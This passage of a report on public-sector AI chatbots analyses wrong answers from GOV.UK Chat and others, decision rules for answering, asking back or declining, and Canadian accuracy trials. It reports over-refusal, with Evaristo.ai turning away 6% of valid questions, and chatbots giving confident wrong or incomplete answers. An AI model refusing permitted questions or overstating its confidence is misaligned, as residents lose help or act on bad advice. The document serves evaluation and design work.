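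The complaint that drew the most attention concerned Tax-Free Childcare, a government top-up worth up to £2,000 a year for most children. A parent loses it if their expected adjusted net income (income after certain deductions) goes over £100,000. Horton (2026), in *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot*, cites a Times report that the tax expert Dan Neidle had found misleading answers about the childcare threshold and capital gains tax.

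*The model is not the service*, by the consultancy Bearing & Course Advisory (2026), describes the childcare exchange. The chatbot was asked what would happen to someone's eligibility if their income rose from £99,000 to £100,000. It reportedly replied that they would remain eligible because the scheme had no upper income limit affecting them at that level.

The chatbot's conclusion may well have been correct, because the rise takes the parent to exactly £100,000 and the support ends only above that. But one more pound of savings interest could end the support, and the chatbot did not mention the threshold or ask whether the £99,000 was salary or adjusted net income. DSIT rejects the criticism and maintains that the chatbot responded appropriately, according to National Technology News' *UK government launches Claude-powered AI chatbot*. The two positions are compatible if DSIT was judging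 the conclusion and Neidle the missing condition, but the missing condition matters more to a parent about to accept a pay rise.

LITRG found a plainer error when it asked whether capital gains tax would be due on a house given to a sister. The chatbot said no, but the law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver may owe tax despite receiving no money. The chatbot did better on a question about £5,000 of bank interest, giving the correct £10,000 threshold for registering to file a tax return and adding that other factors might still require one.

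LITRG judged accuracy on its questions to be below 90%, but gave no figure and stressed that its sample was small and only about tax. None of the outside tests can establish an error rate, but they show that answers can still omit a condition after two years of pilots and a strict marking scheme.

### Four ways a grounded answer goes wrong

MyCity's builders also restricted it to official pages, and it still gave false answers. Legal research tools have had a similar problem. In 2024 Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford University tested RAG tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on about 200 legal questions. Between 17% and 33% of the responses, depending on the tool, contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim. Newer models have surpassed the ones behind those tools, so the rates are out of date. Later work has done more to trace where such errors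 begin.

Sometimes the right passage never reaches the model. This may have happened when Which? asked GOV.UK Chat about tax on rental income. The answer correctly gave the £1,000 tax-free allowance and the registration deadline, but left out the new digital reporting rules for landlords with income over £50,000. The chatbot had access to this information, because it gave the rules' thresholds and dates when Which? asked about them directly. Either the search for the first question did not return the rules, or the model received them and left them out.

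*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often the supplied text contains enough information to answer the question, using three public sets of questions. The share was highest in FreshQA, where people had chosen the supporting web pages by hand. In MuSiQue, whose questions require combining two to four facts, 55.4% came with too little information. Raising the maximum length of the text from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens helped modestly, and raising it further to 10,000 made almost no difference. A builder therefore cannot rely on sending the model more text to make up for poor selection.

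A passage may also be relevant without being sufficient. A Northshire page on how to apply for the heating grant is relevant to whether a household on £19,200 qualifies, but does not answer that question. Joren and colleagues define a set of passages C as sufficient context for a question Q if and only if some answer A′ is plausible for Q given the information in C.

The definition does not require anyone to know the correct answer, so a live service can apply it before replying. The researchers had Gemini 1.5 Pro sort 115 difficult examples that people had already labelled, and its labels matched theirs 93% of the time. Because the sample was small, the true rate could be from about 87% to 96%.

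The definition has two gaps that matter for public services. Passages can be sufficient under it but wrong, as when last year's page gives a limit of £18,500. Passages can also leave out a rule. If they give the income limit but not the savings limit, "yes, you qualify" is a plausible answer based on them, so a checker could well judge them sufficient, and the household with £14,000 in savings would get bad advice.

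Joren and colleagues then compared how models behaved with and without sufficient context. The larger models of the time (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5) usually answered correctly when the context was sufficient. When it was not, they often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Smaller models often made up an answer or declined even when the context was sufficient. Better search would therefore have removed many of the larger models' errors but fewer of the smaller models' errors. Later models may well decline more readily, so a buyer should repeat the test on the model it intends to use.

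When the passages don't contain enough information to answer a question, a model can draw on what it learned in training. The leading models in the study correctly answered between 35% and 62% of the questions that lacked sufficient context. Some of these answers must have drawn on training, and others may have been lucky guesses or have combined a hint in the text with information from training. Many correct answers remained even after the researchers removed the questions that the models could answer without any passages.

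An ordinary accuracy test would count all of these answers as correct. They should still concern a benefits office, because a model that answers from its training instead of the retrieved passage will give a false answer as soon as the rule changes. Suppose Northshire's search returns a passage about the grant that does not mention the income limit. A model that learned the £20,000 limit in training will seem well grounded until the council raises the limit to £21,000.

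Lastly, a model can wrongly combine conditions from different rules. DSIT's record presents the ability to combine several pages as an advantage over ordinary search, and for many questions it is, but the model has to work out which facts belong together. Joren and colleagues give the example of a man called Bob. A passage that gives New York as his mother's birthplace does not establish that Bob was born there, but passages that name his mother as Alice and say all her children were born in New York do. In their study, when the context was insufficient, models were especially prone to answer wrongly instead of declining if the question needed several such steps.

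The capital gains error could have arisen this way. Gifts between spouses are usually free of the tax, so a model that applied the spouse rule to a sister would give the answer LITRG received. But the chatbot could also have given that answer because it failed to retrieve the right page or because the model relied on false information from its training. Only the log of retrieved passages could show which happened.

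### MÖVE's measure of faithfulness

The German benchmark *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) tests how closely models keep to a text when given the right one. Researchers at Bundesdruckerei, Germany's federal printing company, compared 39 models on tasks from public administration. Their hallucination criterion reuses a score called faithfulness, the share of an answer's claims that the supplied text supports.

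The averages ran from 0.20 for Smollm2 1.7B, a very small model, to 0.83 for Mixtral 8x22B. Models with more than 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) averaged 0.81, and those with 20 billion or fewer averaged 0.61, though the small model Phi-4 also reached 0.81.

The type of text mattered as much as the size of the model:

| Question set | Questions | Average length of supplied text | Mean faithfulness |
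|---|---|---|---|
| German-QuAD (Wikipedia) | 4,710 | 214 words | 0.76 |
| KIKC QA (public administration) | 72 | 394 words | 0.76 |
| FAQ-LAW (whole laws) | 129 | 5,573 words | 0.54 |

Qwen3 4B ranked first of the 39 models on the short administrative passages but 20th on the laws, where its faithfulness fell from 0.88 to 0.63. This gives some support to splitting pages into chunks, as GOV.UK Chat does.

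Length is probably only part of the explanation. Dalerci and colleagues also point to precise legal terms and to reference answers that staff had not checked. The instructions differed too. Dalerci and colleagues told the model what to write if the short passages did not contain the answer, but gave it no such option for the laws, where they asked for an answer that the public could easily understand. Following that instruction meant rephrasing the law, and the grader, GPT-4o Mini, marked down paraphrases and reasonable inferences even when they were correct.

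A score of 0.54 therefore does not mean that 46% of the claims were false. Dalerci and colleagues treat the scores as a coarse indicator. Like any check of individual statements, the scores also do not detect information that an answer leaves out.

GPT-OSS 120B ranked first for factual correctness but 17th for faithfulness. Its answers matched the reference answers well but included claims that the grader could not find in the source text. Strict grading may explain part of the gap, and additions from memory or inference may explain the rest. A council that chose the model on correctness alone would not notice the unsupported claims until a rule changed.

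Northshire can tell which of these problems it has by running the same 200 questions twice, first giving the model the passages that the search found and then giving it passages that staff picked by hand. If 30 answers are wrong or incomplete in the first run and 12 in the second, better search could remove up to 18 errors. Fixing the other 12 would take clearer instructions or a different model.

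## Deciding when to answer, ask back or decline, and checking what was written

Better search and a better model would remove some of Northshire's errors, but the chatbot will still get some questions that it lacks the evidence to answer safely. It can answer anyway, ask the resident for more detail, or decline. The consequences of each choice vary a great deal between subjects, so a single confidence threshold for the whole service will suit few of them.

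### When an answer is worth the risk

Suppose a right answer is worth b to the person who asked, a wrong one costs c, and declining costs r, which is mainly the trouble of finding the answer elsewhere. If the chatbot's chance of being right is p, answering is worth pb − (1 − p)c on average, and declining is worth −r. The chatbot should answer when

$$pb - (1-p)c > -r$$

which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{c - r}{b + c}$$

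If b is 1 and r is 0, this is the rule for guessing on a test that deducts c points for a wrong answer.

Northshire can roughly estimate the cost of a wrong answer for two kinds of question. A wrong answer about the civic centre's opening hours sends someone on a wasted bus trip, at a cost of £6. For the heating grant, the council earlier estimated an average loss of £160 for people who act on a wrong answer, and 40% of those given one do, so each wrong answer costs £64 on average. The other figures are again illustrative.

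| | Opening hours | Grant eligibility |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a right answer (b) | £2 | £5 |
| Cost of a wrong answer (c) | £6 | £64 |
| Cost of declining (r) | £1 | £4 |
| Answer if the chance of being right is above | 62.5% | 87% |
| Average value of answering at 80% | £0.40 | −£8.80 |
| Value of declining | −£1 | −£4 |

A chatbot with an 80% chance of being right should therefore give the opening hours but not rule on the grant.

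The £64 averages two kinds of mistake. A wrong "no" costs a household £300, and a wrong "yes" costs it £20. With 40% of people acting on the answer, the average costs per wrong answer are £120 and £8, and the thresholds are 93% for "no" and 31% for "yes". The "yes" threshold would rise if the council counted the time it spends on hopeless applications, but the chatbot should still need much stronger evidence to turn someone away than to suggest that they apply.

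The cost of declining depends on where people go next. Suppose they ring the council, lose k in waiting time, and get a right answer with probability q. Then r equals k + (1 − q)c − qb, and the threshold simplifies to

$$p > q - \frac{k}{b + c}$$

The chatbot should answer if its chance of being right is higher than the telephone line's chance minus a small allowance for the wait. If the wait costs £4 and Northshire's staff get 92% of grant questions right, the threshold is 86%. If they were only as accurate as the Canadian tax agency's staff, who answered 56% of benefits questions from auditors accurately, the threshold would fall to 50%.

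### Estimating the chance of being right

The formula needs a value for p, and the easiest way to get one is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage with each answer. These percentages are often too high. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, reported near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. *Position* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results during training, can make overconfidence worse.

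Larger models can do better. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, put 99 trivia questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model answered with a stated confidence, then answered the same question three more times. The researchers compared the stated confidence with the share of repeats that agreed with the first answer. They judged each by the chance that it was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one, so random scores would get 50%.

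| | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 95.6% | 93.7% |
| Agreement between repeated answers | 76.5% | 79.0% |

Agreement did worse because the models often repeated their mistakes. All three repeats supported the wrong answer in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude's eight. This is compatible with Kalai and colleagues' finding that declining when two answers disagree removes many errors, because comparing answers can catch guesses but not errors the model makes consistently. An old benefit limit, repeated for years in the training text, is a likely source of such consistent errors.

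The percentages in the table are rough because there were so few errors. They also measure only ranking, while the answering rule needs a confidence figure that is accurate in absolute terms. When DeepSeek judged its own answers in a separate step, its average confidence was 78%, although 91% of the answers were right. Rewording the request for a confidence figure moved between 4% and 9% of the answers across a threshold of 80%, so a council could change who gets an answer by editing one sentence of its instructions.

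*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) says that combining the two signals may help, but Meyer and colleagues found no reliable gain from simply averaging them. Their trivia test also left out facts that change over time, which are the facts a benefits office most needs warnings about.

A grounded chatbot can also use its search scores to decide whether to answer. A high score for the top passage suggests that the search found the right subject, and a wide gap between the first and second passages suggests that no other passage matched nearly as well. These scores don't depend on the answering model. But they measure only how well a passage matches the question, so last year's page about a grant can score highly even if it is out of date.

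Whichever signal Northshire uses, it has to convert the score into a probability by checking real answers. If staff mark 400 grant answers whose top search score was above 0.8 and find 360 of them right, the council can estimate that answers in that band have a 90% chance of being right. The margin of error is about three points, so the band just clears the 87% threshold. Staff would have to repeat the check with a new model or search index, because either would change the relation between scores and accuracy.

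### Asking back

A chatbot is often unlikely to answer correctly because the question lacks a detail. Someone who types "I need help with my heating" may want the grant, a boiler repair in a council flat, or advice on bills. Someone who asks about the grant and mentions only income has left out savings. GOV.UK Chat's team added clarifying questions, which help if the possible replies lead to different answers. Asking about savings is therefore useful, while asking for the resident's age is not, because the answer would be the same at any age.

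If the chatbot is unsure what a question is about, it can offer the user a short list of intents to choose from. *Conformal Intent Classification and Clarification for Fast and Accurate Intent Recognition* (den Hengst, Altmeyer and colleagues, 2024) describes a statistical rule for setting the length of that list. The builder chooses an error rate, α, and the list then contains the right intent with a probability of at least 1 − α.

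Northshire could apply the method to the 800 test questions whose right intent its staff have already marked. For each one, the software takes the share that the classifier gave to the right intent and subtracts it from 1, so a bad miss gets a high score. It sorts the 800 scores from lowest to highest and, for an error rate of 5%, takes the one in position

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil = \lceil 801 \times 0.95 \rceil = 761$$

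If the 761st score is 0.80, the software lists every intent with a share of at least 0.20 for a new question. The question from the intent-based design had shares of 0.63 for eligibility, 0.23 for how to apply and 0.14 for payment dates, so the software would list eligibility and how to apply.

The method works because a new question of the same kind as the 800 is equally likely to take any of the 801 places in the ranking. It falls in the first 761 places 95% of the time, and whenever it does, the list includes the correct intent.

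If the list has one intent, the chatbot displays the answer. If it has two to seven, the chatbot asks which one the person meant. If it has more than seven, the chatbot asks the person to rephrase or passes them to staff. Den Hengst and colleagues based the limit of seven on psychological research into how much people can hold in mind, and they call for more research on how the length of the list affects users' satisfaction.

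The 95% is an average over all questions. Northshire's common intents account for 600 of the 800 questions and its less common ones for 200. Coverage of 99% for the first group and 83% for the second would satisfy the guarantee, but the list would omit the right option much more often for residents with less common problems. The guarantee also no longer holds when the questions change, such as after a new scheme opens, and it does not apply to questions that match no intent. It covers only whether the right option is on the list, so the resident may still pick the wrong one or get an out-of-date text.

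Real questions were also much harder than benchmark ones. On a public set of questions with 150 intents, the method reached 99% coverage and narrowed 97% of questions to a single intent. On about 20,000 Dutch questions to a bank, with 61 intents and a coverage target of 90%, it reached 91% but narrowed only a quarter of the questions to one intent. It rejected 11% as too ambiguous and answered the remaining two-thirds or so with a clarifying question that offered 3.5 options on average. Always offering the top five intents also covered 91%, but the lists were longer and every user had to be asked a question.

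The standard version was unreliable at spotting questions the chatbot should not answer. On one test, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.07. Tuning the settings on examples of such questions raised the score to 0.91, but those settings would also produce more and longer lists for ordinary questions.

### Tlaxcala's three-way choice

The Mexican state of Tlaxcala runs a chatbot that answers, asks back or abstains. *Governed Sovereign RAG for Public Administration* (Cruz Degante, 2026) describes its design and reports eight weeks of use on the state's website. The chatbot covers 1,143 official procedures, each with a record of eleven fields such as cost, requirements and office address. Splitting pages into chunks could separate a fee from its procedure, so the software stores each record whole. A telephone directory of 924 offices has its own index. When Cruz Degante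 put the procedures and the directory in one index, the right procedure came first for 85% of test questions, compared with 92% when they were separate.

The software searches by meaning and by exact words, and a second model then scores how well each leading candidate fits the question, from 0 to 1. The rules that follow are slightly simplified here:

- The chatbot abstains if the question names something outside the state's authority, such as the federal tax service, or if even the best candidate fits very poorly.
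- It asks back if the best candidate scores below 0.35, or if another scores at least half as much as the best.
- Otherwise it provisionally treats the question as specific and compares the top two candidates again.

For this last comparison, the software converts the ranking scores into shares that add up to 1, as an intent classifier does. If no procedure's title closely matches the question and the logarithm of the ratio between the top two shares is below 0.35 (a ratio of about 1.42), the person gets a menu showing each option's agency and cost. Shares of 0.52 and 0.40, with a ratio of 1.3, would produce a menu, and shares of 0.60 and 0.30 would produce an answer.

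Most answers are templates that the software fills in from the official record. When a template is not enough, a small language model, Qwen 2.5 3B, writes the answer under instructions to extract information from the record without adding to it. This differs from the usual RAG design, in which the model writes the answers.

Cruz Degante reports that 89.47% of the 380 interactions needed no free generation. That is not the share of people who got a template answer:

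| Reply | Interactions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Official record in a template | 108 | 28.4% |
| Menu from the second comparison | 64 | 16.8% |
| Stored answer to a similar question | 48 | 12.6% |
| Prepared guide to a situation | 42 | 11.1% |
| Abstention | 48 | 12.6% |
| Menu from the first set of rules | 30 | 7.9% |
| Text written by the language model | 40 | 10.5% |

The paper counts the first four rows, 69% of the total, as direct answers. But the second row comes from the component that offers menus when two procedures are close, and its average margin was well below the cut-off. Without those 64 interactions, about 52% got an immediate answer that the model had not written.

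The routing can also respond to details that should not matter. When someone opened with "I am a woman and I want to register my trademark", the search tended to shift towards welfare programmes. The team wrote a rule that removes such introductions unless they might affect eligibility. In a test of five pairs of questions, each pair with and without the introduction, the rule raised the number of pairs with consistent results from two to five. When a detail such as an occupation came in the middle of the sentence, only six of ten pairs led to the same result.

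Cruz Degante designed the system he evaluated. Two analysts who had not worked on the software marked the live replies independently, though they belong to the state bodies that run the service. Traffic was light, at about seven interactions a day. Cruz Degante chose the routing thresholds by hand using 60 questions, and his team wrote some of the rules for this website. Without those rules, the system ranked the right procedure first or correctly abstained on 77.5% of 200 test questions, down from 86.5%. Another state should expect a result closer to 77.5% until it has written its own rules.

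### What a clarifying question costs

On the same 200 test questions, Tlaxcala's chatbot had a "safe coverage" of 93.00%, or 186 questions. It immediately gave the right answer or correctly abstained on 103 of these, and on the other 83 it showed a menu that either contained the right procedure or at least avoided a false answer.

On the live website, however, 16 of the 30 people who got a menu from the first set of rules never replied. All 14 who did reply reached the right procedure. If the same 53.33% drop-off applied to the test questions, the chatbot would resolve

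$$\frac{103 + 83 \times \frac{14}{30}}{200} = 70.87\%$$

The precision is misleading, because 14 replies out of 30 are consistent with a true reply rate anywhere from 28% to 66%. Over that range, the result runs from 63% to 79%. The calculation overstates success in one respect, because ten of the 83 menus were shown for questions outside the catalogue and so had no right option. It may also understate success, because the right procedure usually headed the menu and some people may have left once they had seen what they needed. Cruz Degante estimates 88.37% if those menus count as successes.

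Whether the menus are worth having depends on what happened to the people who left. Cruz Degante also tested a simple cutoff, which answered when the best candidate's score was high enough and otherwise declined. The published counts allow a full comparison:

| Outcome for 200 test questions | Simple cutoff | Three-way choice |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer or correct abstention at once | 153 | 103 |
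| Menu | 0 | 86 |
| Valid question refused | 38 | 4 |
| Wrong procedure shown | 9 | 7 |

The three-way choice refused far fewer valid questions than the simple cutoff but showed almost as many wrong procedures. If nobody who left a menu without replying found an answer, the three-way choice would resolve about 142 questions and the cutoff 153. The three-way choice resolves more only if a fair number of those users found the right entry on the screen. Tlaxcala could check this by recording which links people open after they see a menu.

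Northshire can add drop-off to its own calculation. Let g be the share of people who reply to a clarifying question, and p′ the chance of a right answer once they have. If leaving costs a person as much as a refusal does, asking is worth

$$g\,[\,p'b - (1-p')c\,] - (1-g)\,r$$

Suppose a reply raises the chance of being right from 80% to 97%, and that 14 in 30 people reply, as in Tlaxcala.

| Average value | Opening hours | Grant eligibility |
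|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | £0.40 | −£8.80 |
| Ask first | £0.29 | −£0.77 |
| Decline | −£1 | −£4 |

The chatbot should answer the question about opening hours, perhaps naming the building it has assumed. It should ask back about the grant, even though more than half of the people may leave. All three values for the grant are negative, so the council would gain most by making the chatbot's question easier to answer, for example with two buttons for savings above and below £10,000.

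### Refusing too much in Portugal, and choosing for the user in Buenos Aires

Portugal's gov.pt assistant opened at the end of 2024 and answers questions about more than 2,300 public services, according to *You can now talk to the gov.pt portal's new virtual assistant* (2024), an announcement by AMA, the agency then in charge. It uses RAG with a commercial language model. Cruz Degante lists it together with a system called Evaristo.ai, but the 6% false refusal rate given there, meaning the share of valid questions turned away, applies only to Evaristo.ai.

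Researchers at the University of Lisbon built Evaristo.ai as a rival that could run on the state's own computers, and reported the test in *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (Branco, Gomes and colleagues, 2026). Evaristo.ai first retrieves up to ten titles of pages or sections and has the model decide whether the question matches any of them. It answers only if there is a match. Otherwise, it tells the person that the question is outside its field and invites them to rephrase, without offering a menu.

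The check wrongly refused 6% of 252 valid questions, or about 15. It correctly refused 86% of 42 questions outside its scope and let through about six. The team had designed some of the 42 to sound official, such as how to claim back the cost of a tarot consultation. On Tlaxcala's test, the three-way system refused 3% of valid questions. The two tests used different questions, and the samples are too small to establish that the difference between 6% and 3% is real.

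The live gov.pt assistant declined all 61 unsuitable questions that Branco and colleagues put to it, such as a request to diagnose depression, and Evaristo.ai declined 60. The researchers don't report how often gov.pt refuses valid questions. They also rated the quality of both systems' answers from 0 to 5. On short, direct questions, Evaristo.ai scored 4.14 and gov.pt scored 4.02. On wordier versions, Evaristo.ai scored 3.97 and gov.pt scored 4.01. The grader was Llama 3.3 70B, which the researchers' own model is derived from, so its scores may be biased towards Evaristo.ai's style. Even without that bias, a gap of 0.12 is weak evidence that one system answers better than the other.

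A refusal on gov.pt causes the user less trouble because the service offers a person instead. When the assistant does not understand a request or cannot follow it up, the user can move to a live chat with the contact centre or request a telephone call, according to ARTE's *Terms and conditions of the gov.pt portal chat support* (2025). In the answering formula, a good handover lowers r and so raises the threshold, which means the chatbot can be more cautious. The same terms disclaim liability for inaccurate information.

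Boti, the city of Buenos Aires's assistant, handles more than 3 million conversations a month on WhatsApp. *Meet Boti*, by Rappan, Blasi and Blanco, describes a version the city developed with Amazon's cloud division that uses language models to answer questions about more than 1,300 procedures. Many of these procedures are hard to tell apart, such as renewing a driving licence and reprinting one. The builders therefore sorted similar procedures into groups of about five and had a model describe how each differs from the others in its group.

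When someone asks a question, Boti retrieves summaries that contain these descriptions. If the top two search scores are close, a language model compares the summaries with the question, discards those that don't fit and reorders the rest. Tlaxcala's chatbot would show a menu at this point. Boti's method saves people an extra step, at which some would give up, but they don't see that there were other possible matches.

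The best version ranked the right procedure first for 98.9% of 1,908 test questions, weighted by how often people visit each procedure's page. The builders had generated the questions from known procedures, so each question had a single right answer. Someone who has lost an expired licence and types "I need a new licence" may not know which procedure applies, and the test cannot measure how often the model guesses wrong in such cases. City experts also reviewed a sample of the replies, but the published results cover only the local dialect, with 98% accuracy in the use of "vos" for "you" and 92% in a form of the future tense. Rappan and colleagues give no figure for factual accuracy.

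Boti also needs a way to decline when the fault is technical. Sindicatura General de la Ciudad's *Gestión del Chatbot "Boti"* (2025), an audit of the first half of 2025, found that Boti did not tell people when one of the 99 outside services it connects to was down. People received unfinished answers or got stuck in conversational loops. The city's auditors recommended a standard notice, which would be about the simplest way for a chatbot to decline.

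### Checking numbers and links before the answer goes out

Once a chatbot has decided to answer, software can still inspect the text. In Tlaxcala, it finds every sum of money in a generated answer, including multiples of the UMA, a unit that Mexican law uses to set fees and fines. It then looks for each one in the official record that the search returned. With N(y) for the amounts in the answer and N(d) for those in the record, the answer passes if

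$$N(y) \subseteq N(d)$$

If an answer contains any amount that is not in the record, the software discards the answer and shows the template. The check doesn't need a second language model, so it always gives the same result for the same text. In a test, it caught all 40 wrong amounts that the team had planted and raised no false alarms on 40 clean answers.

The analysts found no invented amounts in the 40 answers that the model wrote for the public. The check never had to step in, so the credit belongs to the model and its instructions. Nor does a clean sample of 40 prove that the rate is zero. If the true rate were θ, the chance of seeing no invented amounts would be (1 − θ)<sup>40</sup>. Setting this equal to 2.5%, the usual cut-off for one end of a 95% interval, gives

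$$\theta = 1 - 0.025^{1/40} = 8.81\%$$

The model could therefore invent an amount in one in twelve answers and still produce a clean sample by luck. Since it wrote only 10.5% of the replies, that worst case comes to about 0.9% of all interactions. To bring the upper limit for generated answers below 1%, the analysts would need 368 of them with no invented amounts. At five answers a week, that would take almost a year and a half.

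The audits did find other errors. In a sample of 40 replies to specific questions, most of them templates, two described the wrong procedure because the search had picked a similar one. Three of the 40 generated answers left out a minor condition. In the separate benchmark, four of 20 questions about procedures missing from the catalogue got a confident answer about something else. An amount check would miss all of these errors, because it only confirms that a fee appears in the record used, even if that record is the wrong one.

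Checks on citations come in two strengths. A link check confirms that the search really returned each page the answer cites, which stops the model from inventing references. A support check uses another language model to judge whether the cited passage backs each sentence. Applied to Northshire's heating grant, the three checks should perform roughly as follows:

| Error in the answer | Amount check | Link check | Support check |
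|---|---|---|---|
| "The grant is £450" | Catches | Misses | Usually catches |
| "Enclose a boiler certificate" | Misses | Misses | Usually catches |
| "The savings limit is £20,000" | Misses | Misses | Usually catches |
| A link to a page that does not exist | Misses | Catches | Catches |
| The old £18,500 limit, from last year's page | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| "You can apply", without the savings limit | Misses | Misses | Usually misses |
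| "You will get £300", to a household with £14,000 in savings | Misses | Misses | Catches only if it also compares the household with the rules |

In the third row, £20,000 appears on the page as the income limit, so the amount check passes it. The check can also block a true statement. If the model converted £300 a year to £25 a month, the software would discard the answer because £25 is not on the page.

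In the last row, the amount is right, the link works and the page is current, but the answer is wrong because the household doesn't qualify for the £300. To catch this error, the chatbot has to check the household's circumstances against every condition of the scheme, which ordinary code can do more reliably than a language model. Northshire could write the two limits into a short program. The language model would extract the income and savings from the conversation, the chatbot would ask for whichever was missing, and the program would choose the template. The model might still misread "£2,000 a month" as a yearly income, so the template should begin with the figures the program used: "This answer is for a household with an income of £24,000 a year and savings of £4,000."

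## Testing the service and deciding whether it is accurate enough

Automatic checks stop some errors, but Northshire still needs to know how many get through. It can find out by asking the chatbot several hundred questions and having people who know the rules mark the answers. The score will depend heavily on the choice of questions and what counts as a mistake.

### Building the test

Test questions should come from real records, such as call notes, website searches and, once the service is running, the chatbot's own logs. Invented questions are usually clearer and more complete than those residents ask. Residents ask about "the heating money", for example, and forget to mention their savings.

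A random sample of these records would contain few questions on rare subjects, where mistakes may do the most harm. Northshire therefore samples a fixed number of records from each subject. The figures are illustrative.

| Subject | Real questions a month | Expected in a random sample of 500 | Number in the test | Wrong or incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bins, opening hours and similar | 9,000 | 450 | 200 | 8 (4%) |
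| Grants and benefits | 900 | 45 | 200 | 20 (10%) |
| Homelessness and eviction | 100 | 5 | 100 | 12 (12%) |

The chatbot failed 40 of the 500 test questions, or 8%. Residents would meet fewer errors than that, because hard questions are much rarer in real traffic than in the test. To estimate the live error rate e, Northshire multiplies each subject's error rate by its share w of real questions and adds up the results:

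$$e = \sum_h w_h e_h = 0.90 \times 4\% + 0.09 \times 10\% + 0.01 \times 12\% = 4.6\%$$

The council should report the 12% error rate for homelessness questions alongside the overall rate, which doesn't show it. A random sample might well have missed the problem, since a chatbot with a 12% error rate has a 53% chance of answering five questions in a row correctly.

For each test question, someone who works on the policy writes a reference answer and lists the conditions that any good answer must include. A second expert checks the reference answer against the official page. Markers then judge the chatbot's answers for correctness and completeness separately, so that they also catch answers that are correct but leave something out.

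Markers should also record how much harm each error could do. Suppose one version of the chatbot makes 30 errors, of which 28 would each cost a resident £4 and two would each cost £300. Another version makes 15 errors, of which five would each cost £4 and ten would each cost £300. If residents acted on all of them, the first version would cost them £712 and the second £3,020, although the second has half the error rate.

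Each language needs its own test questions, and the test should also include whole conversations. If a resident asks about a heating grant and then says, "What if I have a lodger?", the chatbot can interpret the second question only if it uses the earlier part of the conversation.

A chatbot can also answer the same question differently on different days. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading general chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and marked their answers to 22 of them. It found a handful of clear inconsistencies. Several chatbots also presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. If a chatbot gets a question wrong one time in five, asking it once will miss the fault 80% of the time, but asking it ten times will miss it only 11% of the time. Repeats do not replace a wider range of questions,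 though, because asking 22 questions every day for 70 days still tests the chatbot on only 22 questions.

Finally, Northshire should hide some of the questions from its developers until the last test. If they adjust the chatbot until it passes every question they can see, its score on those questions no longer predicts how it will handle others.

### Canada's three trials of AI Answers

The Canadian government has tested AI Answers, a chatbot for its entire website, and had experts mark a large share of the answers. The chatbot covers subjects from work permits to measles. When a question arrives, it searches government websites and downloads the pages it needs. The government chose this method because its pages change often. GOV.UK Chat instead searches an index of passages prepared in advance. The Canadian trials used the language model GPT-4.1, with extra instructions for ten departments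 and agencies. If someone writes in a language other than English or French, AI Answers translates the question into English, answers it and translates the answer back.

One person asked why their old-age pension kept arriving by cheque when they already had direct deposit for tax refunds. The chatbot explained that the two programmes do not automatically share bank details and linked to the sign-up page.

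| | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | June–July 2025 | October–November 2025 | December 2025–January 2026 |
| Questions | 1,763 | 2,866 | 3,222 |
| Web pages with an invitation | 2 | 12 | 112 |
| Accuracy | 94% | 95% | 96.7% |
| Fully correct and useful | 66% | 80.5% | Not given |
| Positive user feedback | 88% | 77% | 65% |

The accuracy figures count all answers without an error. In the first trial, 28% of answers had no error but were not fully correct and useful. By the second trial, this share fell to 14.5%, a much larger improvement than the one-point rise in accuracy. Some of the remaining faults may be minor. In the third trial, the markers' most common complaint was that a link led to a general topic page instead of the exact page the person needed. But an answer that leaves out a savings limit could also fall into this group, so a benefits office would want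 to see the group broken down by type of fault.

User feedback became less favourable as accuracy rose, perhaps because the third trial covered more complex subjects. User ratings are therefore a poor substitute for expert marking. Guidance from the Government of Canada (2026) tells departments to judge a chatbot by expert-measured accuracy and by how many people report that it solved their problem, not by how many people use it.

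The published sample sizes for the first trial do not match. The government and the original post by the Canadian Digital Service (2025) both report that experts marked 800 answers, which would be 45% of the 1,763 questions. But the results of the second trial give the share marked in the first as 13%, or about 229 answers. The smaller number fits better with the government's report that experts marked 30% of all 7,851 answers. Adding 229 to the 994 answers marked in the second trial and the 1,155 in the third gives 30%, while adding 800 gives 38%.

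With 800 marked answers, the rise from 94% to 96.7% is too large to put down to chance, but with 229, chance could explain it. Even a real rise would not prove that the chatbot had improved, because the invitations appeared on different pages in each trial and brought in different questions.

Follow-up questions in the third trial were "2% more likely to contain errors". The government probably means two percentage points, because a relative increase of 2% would be too small to detect in this sample. In the first two trials, about 31% of questions came after another question in the same session. If that share held in the third, the error rate was roughly 2.7% for opening questions and 4.7% for follow-ups. Testing only single questions would not have shown the higher error rate for follow-ups.

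There is less evidence for languages other than English and French. In the first trial, 8.4% of questions came in 19 other languages, and the answers were less accurate. After the team improved translation and search, markers scored 94 answers in 22 such languages, and the spread of marks was similar to that for English and French. But that is only about four answers per language, too few to judge accuracy in any one language.

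Marking also exposed faults in the website. The employment department found outdated instructions for submitting forms, and the Treasury Board Secretariat found gaps in its pages. By July 2026 a fourth trial had been held and experts from 15 departments had taken part, according to FWD50's conference listing *Build experts into AI. Don't bolt audits on* (2026). The Government of Canada's *Guidance for the design of AI help applications on Canada.ca* gives the expected launch as the 2026–27 financial year.

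### How many questions are enough

If n is the number of marked answers and p the share that are accurate, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

An accuracy of 96.7% measured on 1,155 answers has a margin of error of about one percentage point. At that accuracy, a million questions would produce about 33,000 wrong answers, or between 23,000 and 43,000 given the margin of error. Halving the margin would require marking four times as many answers.

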